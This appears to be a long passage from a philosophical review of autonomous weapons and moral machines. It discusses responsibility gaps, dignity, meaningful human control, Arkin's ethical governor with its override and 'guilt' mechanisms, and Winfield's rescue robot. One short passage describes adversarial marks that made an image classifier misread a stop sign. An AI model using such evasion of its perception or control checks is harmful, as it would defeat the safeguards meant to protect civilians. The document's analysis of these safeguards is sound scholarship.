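The usual reply is that the law already holds commanders responsible for acts they didn't personally commit. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable if she unreasonably fails to prevent her subordinates' crimes. Reason's *Killer Robots* reports that the legal scholars Duncan Hollis and Peter Margulies would hold people responsible in a similar way for the robots they send into battle.

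This deals with premise 3 in most cases. The commander didn't choose to bomb the surrendering soldiers, but she did choose to send the aircraft. That was reckless if she knew it might do such a thing, or if it was so unpredictable that she had no idea what it might do. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that we already treat drunk drivers this way. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace her responsibility back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving.

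Suppose, though, that the aircraft has a better record than human pilots after years of testing, everyone has taken reasonable care, and it still bombs the soldiers. Then nobody was reckless. Sparrow's argument may not need to cover this case, because he accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war. He objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find someone responsible. A better point in his favour is that recklessness is a different wrong from deliberate killing. Even if someone was reckless, no person decided to kill the surrendering soldiers.

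Sparrow's later work is closer to his critics' position. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he writes that when an AI faces ethical questions its designers and users couldn't anticipate, its designers, its users or both become responsible for whatever it does. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI where the stakes are high.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* bears on premise 4 instead. It argues that military robots will inevitably make mistakes, so a useful one should be able to interpret and respond to human blame. This sounds like a sensible way to correct a robot, but it wouldn't be punishment in Sparrow's sense unless the robot suffered, and it probably wouldn't satisfy the families.

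Responsibility gaps can also arise with civilian machines, since a care robot that learns from its patients could cause a death that nobody foresaw. But Premise 1 is harder to defend outside war. Hospitals already use drugs with unpredictable side effects, and a manufacturer or insurer can compensate a family when nobody is to blame. For civilian machines, the gap is mainly a reason to settle in advance who pays and who investigates.

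### Dignity and death by algorithm

The dignity objection is meant to hold even if the machine attacks only lawful targets and someone accepts responsibility for every death. Its best-known supporters are the philosopher Peter Asaro, who defended a ban in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), and Christof Heyns, who reported on lethal robots to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

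1. A decision to kill someone respects their dignity only if whoever makes it can appreciate the value of a human life.
2. A machine can't appreciate this.
3. So letting a machine decide to kill someone violates their dignity, even if a conscientious soldier would have made the same decision.

Heyns said that "death by algorithm" treats people like pests or objects. According to Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), he also thinks the victim loses any chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Sharkey also reports Asaro's partly legal argument that justice requires a person to consider the evidence and alternative interpretations of it before anyone takes a life.

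Many critics of autonomous weapons use Kant's language and say that people have dignity because they can govern their own lives. Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, gives the main reply in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on an ICRC blog. She agrees that killing someone against their will is incompatible with this dignity, but argues that a missile, an air strike or an ordinary bullet violates it just as thoroughly.

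Pop then tries a different account, on which dignity is a high rank that all humans share. Being killed by something of lower rank might then be an insult. But this would imply that a virus or a wild animal violates the dignity of the person it kills, which she finds hard to believe.

Defenders of the objection could say that Pop overlooks that a person chose the missile's target, unlike an autonomous weapon's. This is true of some missiles. But a gunner may shell a wood because he has heard that enemy troops are inside, without knowing who they are, and his shells won't stop for a white flag. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim, a lot of ordinary warfare violates it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, agree that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much to a soldier whether a machine or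 a human kills him. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, adds that simply asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

Landmines are an even closer comparison, since a mine kills whoever steps on it and nobody considers that person at all. Either side can use this comparison. In 2007 Sparrow objected to anti-personnel mines for much the same reason he objected to autonomous weapons: nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Someone who shares that view can accept the comparison and reject both weapons. But Sparrow's rejoinder to two critics, *Robots as "Evil Means"* (2016), mentions that an army can defend a base with mines in a marked area fenced off from civilians. Anyone who finds such a minefield acceptable can't consistently hold that a weapon is always wrong if nobody considers the individual victim.

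The comparison therefore shows that autonomous weapons aren't unique, but not that they are acceptable. Sharkey, who supports a ban, similarly thinks that these weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too, and that "dignity" has too many meanings for a campaign to rely on it alone. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, would put dignity first for tactical reasons, because if campaigners object mainly that the weapons can't tell civilians from combatants, their case will be weak once the weapons can. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, though he still considers it strong enough to justify a ban.

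The people an autonomous weapon might spare also have dignity. If the weapon killed fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do, an army that refused to use it would have to justify the additional deaths by explaining why it is more respectful for a person to do the killing. Dignity may be a reason against these weapons, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh a large difference in deaths.

### Can a machine exercise moral judgement?

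The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted objections that wouldn't depend on the defects of present technology. John Danaher sets out one of theirs in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it down as a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement isn't codifiable.
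3. So autonomous weapons can't exercise moral judgement.

If the argument is sound, it applies not only to weapons but also to a care robot that has to balance a patient's pain against their consent.

Many philosophers accept premise 2. John McDowell argued that however carefully we wrote a moral code, cases would turn up where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that general principles are part of moral judgement at all.

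Some laws of war would be hard for a computer to apply, even though they look like simple rules. Sharkey describes the ICRC's guidance on when a civilian who helps one side becomes a lawful target. The person's actions must do enough harm to military operations, cause that harm directly, and be designed to support one side against the other. To apply this rule, a computer would have to decide, for example, whether a villager who mends a fighter's motorbike causes harm "directly".

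She also reports the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between easy and hard problems of proportionality. Choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children in a nearby school is an easy problem, because software could estimate the deaths each munition would cause. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies any attack near the school.

Premise 1 is weaker. Danaher points out that a machine that learns from examples doesn't need a written moral code. He also mentions emulating a human brain in software, which is still a long way off. Machine learning has become much more capable since he wrote this. Language models now give reasonable answers to moral questions that nobody wrote rules for, so it is hard to argue that a machine needs a complete list of moral rules.

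Some philosophers still think that learning isn't enough. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that machines that learn moral principles from examples can't reproduce human moral reasoning because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish.

This limit on computers is real, but it probably matters little for the care robot. A robot can stop after two seconds and act on the best answer it has found, as people do when they are in a hurry. Turing's proof rules out a method that never fails, but not one that does well on the cases a robot is likely to meet. Nobody has shown that people have an infallible method either.

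### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument assumes that machines could one day make moral decisions as well as people do. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys all the rules and kills only lawful targets, but most of us would still be uneasy about sending him. They think this is because soldiers should kill only for the right reasons. A machine doesn't act for moral reasons at all, so we should be uneasy about sending it too.

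The example may not show this. We distrust the racist partly because we expect him to break the rules when nobody is watching, and that expectation is hard to set aside even when we are told he won't. A machine has no hatred to hide, and an army can test how it behaves. Human soldiers also fire for many reasons, including fear, habit and loyalty to their friends. Few people would call an otherwise lawful attack wrong because the soldier was mainly thinking about getting home.

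Danaher imagines a soldier with good moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. The machine makes fewer factual mistakes, which could matter far more to the people nearby than its motives. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* similarly defends Arkin's use of the average soldier's conduct as the standard.

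Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that the lack of right reasons counts strongly against autonomous weapons, but that a large enough moral improvement over human soldiers could outweigh it. The disagreement is therefore about how much extra harm we should accept for the sake of better motives, which their argument leaves open. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument as unsound.

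They also hoped for an objection that wouldn't count equally against driverless cars. It's doubtful that this one qualifies, since a car that swerves to avoid a child doesn't do so for moral reasons either. They could answer that killing is a weapon's purpose but only a rare accident for a car. That would explain why motives matter more for weapons, but the objection would still apply to cars, only less strongly.

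Sparrow's 2021 argument applies to every moral machine, including those that only give advice. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. Adam must decide whether the doctors should continue treatment, which would probably give his father another decade of life, or let him die, in which case his organs could save three people. Adam puts the details into an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would say, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

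Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral reasoning. Using an app to calculate mortgage payments would be fine, because it doesn't matter who does the sum. But Adam's decision is *his*, and if he regrets it, he can't pass the remorse on to the app. We also listen to moral advice partly because of the adviser's life and character, and a machine has neither. Sparrow concludes that because a machine can't feel remorse, no decision it makes could be an ethical one for the machine itself.

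Gogoshin (2023) replies in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* that doing the right thing is usually harder than knowing what it is. Most moral mistakes come from weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention, and it isn't clear that machines are especially prone to these. Humans may learn to behave well through remorse, but a machine could perhaps notice what matters morally and act on it without feeling anything.

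Sparrow is persuasive about Adam, but the conclusion is narrower than it sounds. A care robot may be unable to be ethical in the sense of having a conscience, but the patient mainly needs it to give the right dose, respect her refusals and call for help when it is unsure. Sharkey doubts that machines will ever manage even this kind of conduct in war, because she thinks it requires empathy and a real understanding of social behaviour. This is a prediction about machines' abilities, and tests could prove it wrong.

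### Losing the skill

Moral judgement seems to be partly a skill that people keep through practice. A nurse learns when to override a patient's wishes by facing the question many times and living with the results. If a robot handles these decisions, she gets less practice and may judge badly when the robot fails or refers a decision back to her. Philosophers call this moral deskilling. It could happen with any machine that takes over moral decisions, and even with one that only advises, if people accept its advice without thinking.

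Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raised this worry about moral machines in general. Heyns made the related point that people who delegate killing in war to machines lose the opportunity to make a moral decision themselves. Delegation may also weaken people's sense that they caused the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite several writers who argue that relying on computers for decisions can have this effect, and worry that commanders could be legally responsible for a weapon without feeling responsible for it.

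The best reply is still Formosa and Ryan's, that people can make the decisions that aren't urgent themselves and use machines as advisers. Gogoshin's version of the Adam story shows how such an adviser might work. Adam has an AI companion, Hal, which has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. He is too distressed to decide about his father, time is running out, and he is close to tossing a coin. He asks Hal what he should do, given his own values and his father's, and accepts that the responsibility is still his. Gogoshin thinks few of us would criticise him for this.

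That seems right for a single emergency, but it doesn't show what would happen if Adam asked Hal every week. An adviser that predicts Adam's choices may also repeat his blind spots, and Gogoshin accepts that a good adviser should point out considerations Adam has missed.

The objection that people will lose moral skills by relying on machines is a prediction, so evidence could settle much of it. Researchers could compare how well nurses handle difficult cases before and after a year of working with a robot. If those skills do fade, regular practice might maintain them, as simulator training does for pilots' manual flying. The objection is therefore a better argument for training and limits on delegation than for a ban.

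### The alternative: meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons accept some automation but want "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 helped to establish. The idea is that humans should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. It attracted wide support, but designers and officials had no detailed account of what it required.

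Keeping a person in the loop isn't enough, because an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of every attack but may have no idea whether the target is lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to give a better account of what is needed, starting from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. According to the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, someone is responsible for an act if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A severe agoraphobic may see good reason to go outside and help an injured stranger but be unable to, because his phobia doesn't respond to reasons. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because she chose to rely on the coin.

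Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines. They propose two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing. A hypothetical drone could search a stretch of road for enemy supply lorries and attack them without human approval.

**Tracking** means that the drone's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. Suppose the commander wants to destroy the lorries but not if there are children nearby. The drone has to meet two tests, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge:

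- If there were children near the lorry, the drone would detect them.
- If there were no children, it wouldn't report any.

The drone must then act on what it finds, by holding its fire if the target is a school bus. This requirement covers what the drone would do in other situations as well as what it does in trials, because it could pass every trial by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies very accurately by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. If most of the lorries in the drone's training pictures were on dirt tracks, the drone might have learned to detect dirt tracks instead of lorries. It could then do well in trials but attack a school bus on a farm road.

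**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the drone understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects.

To be responsible for a drone's attack, the same person has to understand both how reliable the drone is and that they will have to answer for the attack. Suppose the drone's programmers know that it makes mistakes on farm roads, but assume that dealing with this is the army's job. The commander knows that she will have to answer for the attack, but because of poor training she thinks the drone is more reliable than it is. Each has only half of the required understanding, so if the drone hits a bus, there is a responsibility gap, even though nobody meant any harm and somebody knew about the fault.

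Tracing therefore requires more than signing a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon: how accurate it is, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether her staff can switch it off at once, whether the enemy can hack it, and how well its operators have been trained. A busy commander probably could not judge all of this just because a procedure told her to.

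For this reason they reject the legal scholar Mark Roorda's view that existing NATO targeting procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. But they disagree with Asaro too, who thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. On their account, the commander could be in control of the drone hours after launching it, if it tracked the right reasons and she understood it well enough. In 2018 they thought no robot could track those reasons in a complicated environment such as a modern battlefield.

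The theory also helps with Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers. His aircraft attacks them for reasons of its own, which no human shares, so it fails the tracking condition, and an army that required meaningful human control couldn't use it. Sparrow and the supporters of human control would both reject the aircraft, but they differ over whether a weapon could choose its own targets and still respond to human reasons. If it can, Sparrow's premise about the commander doesn't apply to that weapon, because the decision is in an important sense still hers.

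One difficulty is deciding whose reasons the machine should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow these to be the reasons of the operator, designers, lawmakers or others. They also say that if a commander knows a weapon can't obey the laws of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it tracks her reasons. This helps assign blame, since she is clearly guilty. But it also means that a weapon can meet both conditions and still be used to commit a war crime, so meaningful human control is no substitute for deciding which attacks are acceptable.

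Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open how reliable the tracking has to be. No detector finds every child, and they say only that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. For the drone, that means deciding how many missed children per thousand attacks are too many. Critics didn't want to leave this kind of judgement to a machine, and under meaningful human control a person at least has to make it before the launch and answer for it afterwards.

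The same conditions can apply to civilian machines. A self-driving car should track traffic laws and some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's private interpretation of them. If it can't deal safely with cyclists, separate lanes could help it meet this condition, much like Robbins's envelopment. Tracing is harder to achieve when a car drives itself most of the time but relies on its owner to take over in an emergency. The owner may be legally responsible but too distracted or poorly trained to react, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest studying drivers' actual abilities and changing how they are trained and licensed.

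## A military prototype: Arkin's ethical governor

The tracking condition requires a drone to hold its fire when its commander would have reason to. Almost a decade earlier, Arkin's laboratory had tried to program something like this in a component called the ethical governor. In an interview in Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin says the idea came from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine from running so fast that it damaged itself or its surroundings.

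The governor sits between the behaviour controller, which is the software that picks the robot's next action, and the actuators that move the robot and fire its weapons. It never starts an attack itself. When the controller proposes one, the governor can allow it, change the weapon or the aim, or block it. If it blocks the attack, the robot carries on with its mission, and the governor reports to the planning software and the operator which rule prevented the attack.

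### What the governor stores

Arkin's team stored each rule as a record called a constraint. The one that protects cultural property looks like this:

- Type: prohibition (the only other type is obligation)
- Origin: laws of war
- Status: active
- Description: a short and a long text for people to read
- Classification: a category that helps set the order in which the software checks the rules
- Logical form: TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

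The prohibition applies if both statements in the last line are true. Constraints from the laws of war stay in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission. Those from the rules of engagement go into a short-term memory for the mission.

The prototype didn't use deontic logic, although the team's diagrams mention it. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain that the laws of war are clear enough about what they forbid and require that ordinary logic is sufficient, and that deontic logic would suit healthcare better. The governor also avoids the contradiction that arose with the robot medic, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation.

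The governor can only reason about facts written in the same form as its rules. A separate process therefore turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into short statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" (the area where the orders allow attacks) or "target is near a medical facility". It repeats this each time the controller proposes an attack.

### The order of the checks

Before the governor makes its four checks, the robot must have authority to use lethal force, the target must be militarily necessary, and someone must have accepted responsibility.

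1. **Certainty.** The perception system gives each target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. If this is below the mission's threshold, the robot may not attack, though it could move to get a better look.
2. **Prohibitions.** A single prohibition that applies is enough to block the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
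3. **Obligation.** At least one active order must require the attack.
4. **Collateral damage.** The governor searches for a way to destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians and buildings.

The third check is stricter than the law, which doesn't require a soldier to have orders to attack each lawful target. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that permission alone is not enough. Requiring an explicit order for every attack makes it easier to find the person who authorised it.

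In the fourth check, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, such as damaging a hospital, and picks the one with the least expected harm. It then checks whether the target's importance, which a person has rated from 1 to 5, justifies that much harm. A rating of 1 justifies no collateral damage, 2 justifies low damage, 3 or 4 medium, and 5 high. If the harm is too great, the governor tries the next weapon. If no weapons are left, it blocks the attack. The team chose these values only for illustration.

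Suppose a drone with one bomb and one missile finds three enemy lorries beside some farmhouses. Someone has given the lorries a rating of 2. Here, "low" damage means at most one expected civilian death, and "medium" means two to five. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Invented facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.94 that these are enemy lorries; the threshold is 0.90 | Pass |
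| Prohibitions | Inside the kill zone; no hospital or cultural site nearby | Pass |
| Obligation | Orders say to attack enemy convoys | Pass |
| Collateral damage | At the best release positions, the bomb would kill 4 civilians and the missile 2; the limit is 1 | Fail |

The governor blocks the attack because of the fourth check. If the lorries' rating had been 3, it would have allowed the bomb, with four expected deaths. It wouldn't have evaluated the missile, because the search stops at the first weapon that passes. So the algorithm finds the least harmful way to use the most effective acceptable weapon, which isn't always the least harmful attack.

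### Two simulated missions

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulation software. A simulated drone flew a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The programmers gave the drone a controller that tried to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. The targets had a rating of 2.

In the first mission, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone. The team based the scenario loosely on a real case from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. This was the right result under the rule, but because the rule depended on the location, it would not have applied to the same soldiers at a burial in an open field.

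In the second, harder mission, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack altogether, and an order required the drone to attack convoys. The governor rejected a bomb release position that would have damaged the hospital, and the search continued until it found one that spared both buildings. The governor then allowed the attack, although the people in the taxi might die.

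A missile might have spared the taxi, because in the team's made-up weapon data it could harm civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. But the missile was only 20% effective against a small convoy, while the bomb was 90% effective. The published algorithm did not require the governor to evaluate the missile once it had found an acceptable position for the bomb.

These missions show that the software applied its rules as the team intended, but not that it would protect civilians better than a soldier would. There was no soldier to compare it with, and the simulation supplied most of the facts.

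The biggest assumption is that the robot can tell accurately who is a combatant and how sure it should be. Arkin and colleagues say this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Every later step depends on this. If the perception system is 94% sure that a wedding party's cars are a military convoy, the first check passes, and the order to attack convoys appears to apply. The guests would then count as combatants, so the estimate of civilian harm would leave out their deaths.

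### The responsibility adviser and the override

Arkin's team designed a responsibility adviser partly in answer to Sparrow. They agreed with him that somebody must be responsible for what the weapon does, but thought software could make clear who that was.

Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, and chooses a mission that a superior has approved. The adviser shows a plain-language version of each order to use force, with related cases from the news, and then any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator has to accept these one at a time, then type their name to take responsibility for the mission.

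In the only test that Arkin and colleagues report, an experimenter played an inexperienced user. The adviser displayed the right rules for the funeral mission and for one based on a video in which a helicopter crew shoots three insurgents planting a bomb and is then told to kill the wounded survivor. The team had not yet tested whether real operators would follow the law more closely after using the adviser. An operator could easily click through the screens without thinking. The screens also explain the rules but not how often the robot misidentifies people, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would expect a responsible commander to understand.

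The operator can also override the governor. One person can stop an attack immediately. Two people must authorise an attack that the governor has blocked, and the operator must first tick off every rule the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wise to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system can only err on the side of not firing.

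The operator's override looks risky because it reverses the governor's current verdict, whatever that is. Suppose an operator reverses "fire" to stop an attack, and a second later new evidence changes the governor's verdict to "hold fire". Unless the programmers had guarded against this, the same override would now permit the attack. A separate stop command would be safer.

### The guilt variable

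After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with the governor's prediction. If the damage is significantly greater, the ethical adaptor increases a number called guilt, which cannot fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes. As guilt rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive.

In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter bombed a target and expected no collateral damage, but two civilians died and a building was badly damaged. The adaptor multiplied each kind of harm by a weight and scaled the total by 0.75, for a mission of medium importance:

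0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The 2 is the number of civilian deaths, at one point each. The 50 and 25 are for civilian deaths and building damage, each one level worse than the target's importance allowed. The total was high enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than forecast, and its total reached the maximum of 100. It could then do reconnaissance but not fire until an operator overrode the adaptor or people reviewed the mission.

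The weights were arbitrary, but they made the variable respond much more to bad forecasts than to deaths. If the robot had correctly forecast twenty civilian deaths, and these were within the limit for the target, the formula would have added at most 15 points. This makes some sense for a device meant to catch a faulty estimator, but it isn't much like guilt.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, made a similar complaint about the name in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), comparing the variable to a thermostat and suggesting it be called a "weapons disabler". He also objects to Arkin's claim that a robot shows compassion by keeping to the laws of war, likening the claim to calling his refrigerator compassionate because it has never stopped his children from taking food. Arkin and colleagues state that the robot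 doesn't feel anything. Sharkey is right that a plainer name would mislead fewer officials, though a system that disables weapons could still save lives.

### Sharkey's technical objections

Sharkey's more serious objection is that the governor leaves the hardest work to systems that nobody has built. He calls it a "back-end system" because it has no sensors of its own and can't tell a wounded soldier from a baby. He goes too far in saying it has no inference engine, since the prototype had a simple one that evaluated the constraints, but that engine could only combine the facts it received.

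He thinks robots lack three things they would need to apply the rule of distinction:

- **Adequate sensing.** Cameras and infrared sensors may show that something is a human being, but not much more.
- **A definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code.** The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.
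- **Common sense about the battlefield.** A robot would need this even if its sensors could reliably pick out uniforms.

His example of a weapon in use is the Israeli Harpy, which detects a radar signal, checks a database to see whether it is friendly, and dives onto the radar if it isn't. The Harpy can't tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The governor's search for a weapon and a release position deals only with the easy problem, for which the US military already had software called "bugsplat". The hard problem is whether to attack at all, which he thinks an accountable commander has to judge in context. *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (Sharkey, 2009) had already raised distinction and proportionality as serious ethical concerns.

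Arkin's design keeps a person involved in the hard problem by having them rate the target's importance, but they do so without seeing the scene. The table then fixes how many civilian deaths that rating can justify. If the convoy turns out to be retreating, destroying it may be worth much less than the commander thought, but the fourth check would not lower its rating.

### Arkin's replies

Arkin acknowledges in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that recognising targets, and recognising people who are wounded or surrendering, are profound technical challenges. He doesn't claim to have a system that an army could use, and he supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards.

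Arkin replies that a robot doesn't need all of a person's moral abilities to outperform soldiers in narrow situations where only a few rules matter. He thinks this is achievable, "but not soon and not easily", and sees no fundamental scientific barrier.

In *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), an interview with the legal scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Arkin gives clearing buildings and countering snipers as examples of narrow missions. He also says that such robots belong in high-intensity wars between states and not in counterinsurgency. In Dabringer's volume, he rules out using them in places with a significant civilian population.

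These restrictions address part of Sharkey's objection, because a robot has less need of a general definition of a civilian if almost everyone it meets is a soldier. But they also weaken the case for building the robot, since there are fewer civilians to save. Arkin's survey showing how badly soldiers can behave comes from Iraq, which was largely a counterinsurgency, the kind of war he would keep these robots out of. His team's second simulated mission doesn't fit the restrictions well either, because the target is beside a crowded apartment block.

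Sharkey's first gap has narrowed. In 2012 he thought robots might manage limited visual discrimination, in tightly constrained circumstances, within fifty years, but image recognition has improved much faster than that. His other two gaps are harder to close with better cameras, because a clear picture of a man with a rifle doesn't show whether he is a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats. Soldiers also have trouble telling the difference, so Arkin is right to ask that robots be compared with people.

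That comparison would need more than one overall score. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics who raise the principle of distinction treat reliability as a simple, easily derived measure. For example, a robot could be very reliable against tanks in a desert but dangerous in a town.

### A narrower proposal: weapons that refuse protected targets

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Galliott and Scholz, who both worked at Australian defence research centres, propose a much less ambitious system than Arkin's. They want weapons that can recognise a few protected things and will not attack them: symbols such as the Red Cross, sites such as hospitals, and people who are surrendering. They call this "minimally-just" AI, and describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at "maximally-just" AI. Scholz and Galliott make the same proposal for land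 forces in *AI in Weapons*.

People would still choose the target in the usual way. The weapon would scan the target area for protected objects or behaviour as it approached, and if it detected something the attack's planners had not expected, it would override the attack order and follow a failsafe instruction. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing, a case in which a weapon of this kind might have turned away.

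Galliott and Scholz's weapon has roughly Arkin's second check without the other three. They think that reasoning about everything the law permits, including proportionality, leaves too much room for fatal errors. Their weapon also avoids much of Sharkey's criticism, because a red cross on a white background is far easier to recognise than a civilian. Surrender is harder to recognise, and they accept that the tasks vary in difficulty.

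An enemy could try to protect an ammunition depot by painting a red cross on it. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be illegal, and that armies could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. If the planners already knew about the false symbol, it wouldn't be unexpected, so the weapon wouldn't turn away.

An enemy could also disguise a real symbol so that software missed it. In one experiment, researchers altered a stop sign with marks that looked like wear and tear, and an image classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed sign every time. Another team found that standard detectors, which first locate the sign in a wider scene, still recognised the altered signs. Galliott and Scholz find the second result more realistic but say more research is needed. They want governments to share the code and images so that many people can test them.

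A better argument for the proposal is that its failures are fairly mild. If the weapon fails to detect a red cross, it hits the target that a person chose, as an ordinary missile would today. This would make things worse only if commanders checked targets less carefully because they relied on the software. If the weapon detects a red cross that isn't there, the attack doesn't go ahead. A mistake by Arkin's system can be more serious, because a robot may kill people whom nobody selected.

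The proposal also protects far fewer people. It could have stopped the attack on the cemetery if the weapon had been given the site's location, but it would not have helped the people in the taxi, who, like most civilians, had no protected symbol. It seems worth testing as an addition to weapons that people already aim, but it does little to settle whether a weapon should choose its own targets.

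### Has anyone fielded a governor?

No armed force is publicly known to have fielded Arkin's governor or a similar system. Arkin told Weng in 2017 that the prototype "was not intended to be fielded" and that the project had ended around 2010. He hoped others would use its core ideas, and his own group had moved on to a version for patients and their carers.

According to Sharkey, a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, cited Arkin's work and concluded that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from designing proper rules of engagement. Armies rarely publish their weapons' software, though, so a contractor could have built a system like Arkin's without outsiders knowing.

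## Prototypes in care, rescue and driving

Arkin's team tested its governor only in simulation. Outside the military, a few roboticists tried moral decision-making on small physical robots in laboratories. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two such efforts: Winfield's rescue robot and the Andersons' robot, which reminds patients to take their medicine. Arkin's governor could only restrict attacks that other software proposed, but these two robots could also act to help someone.

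### Winfield's rescue robot

A consequence engine simulates the results of each possible action before a robot acts. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The robot scores the danger of each action to itself and to the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
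|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a slow collision with her is better than letting her fall in.

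This rule gives the person's safety absolute priority, so the robot would wreck itself to reduce her danger from 4 to 3. That may be fine for a cheap robot but not for one that other people depend on.

The team tested the idea with small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the person and drove straight towards a virtual "hole", 60 cm square, that it couldn't detect. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each for ten seconds ahead. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in that half second.

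When the engine predicted that H would fall into the hole, A left its route and drove towards H. H's own collision avoidance then turned H away, and A carried on to its goal. A saved H in every run.

The team then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs:

- A saved one of the two robots in 16 runs.
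- It saved both in 3 runs.
- It saved neither in 14 runs.

A had enough time to save one robot, but it often started towards one, switched to the other and reached neither. When it did succeed, it was largely by luck. Small differences in the robots' starting positions and timing sometimes led the engine to detect danger to one of them first, and A headed for that one.

Winfield and his colleagues had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two robots, because they thought ethicists should decide what the rule should be. But the 14 failures look more like an engineering problem. On almost any ethical view, saving one is better than saving none, and A could have picked a robot at random and stuck with it. Ethicists would have more to contribute if one robot represented a child and the other an adult.

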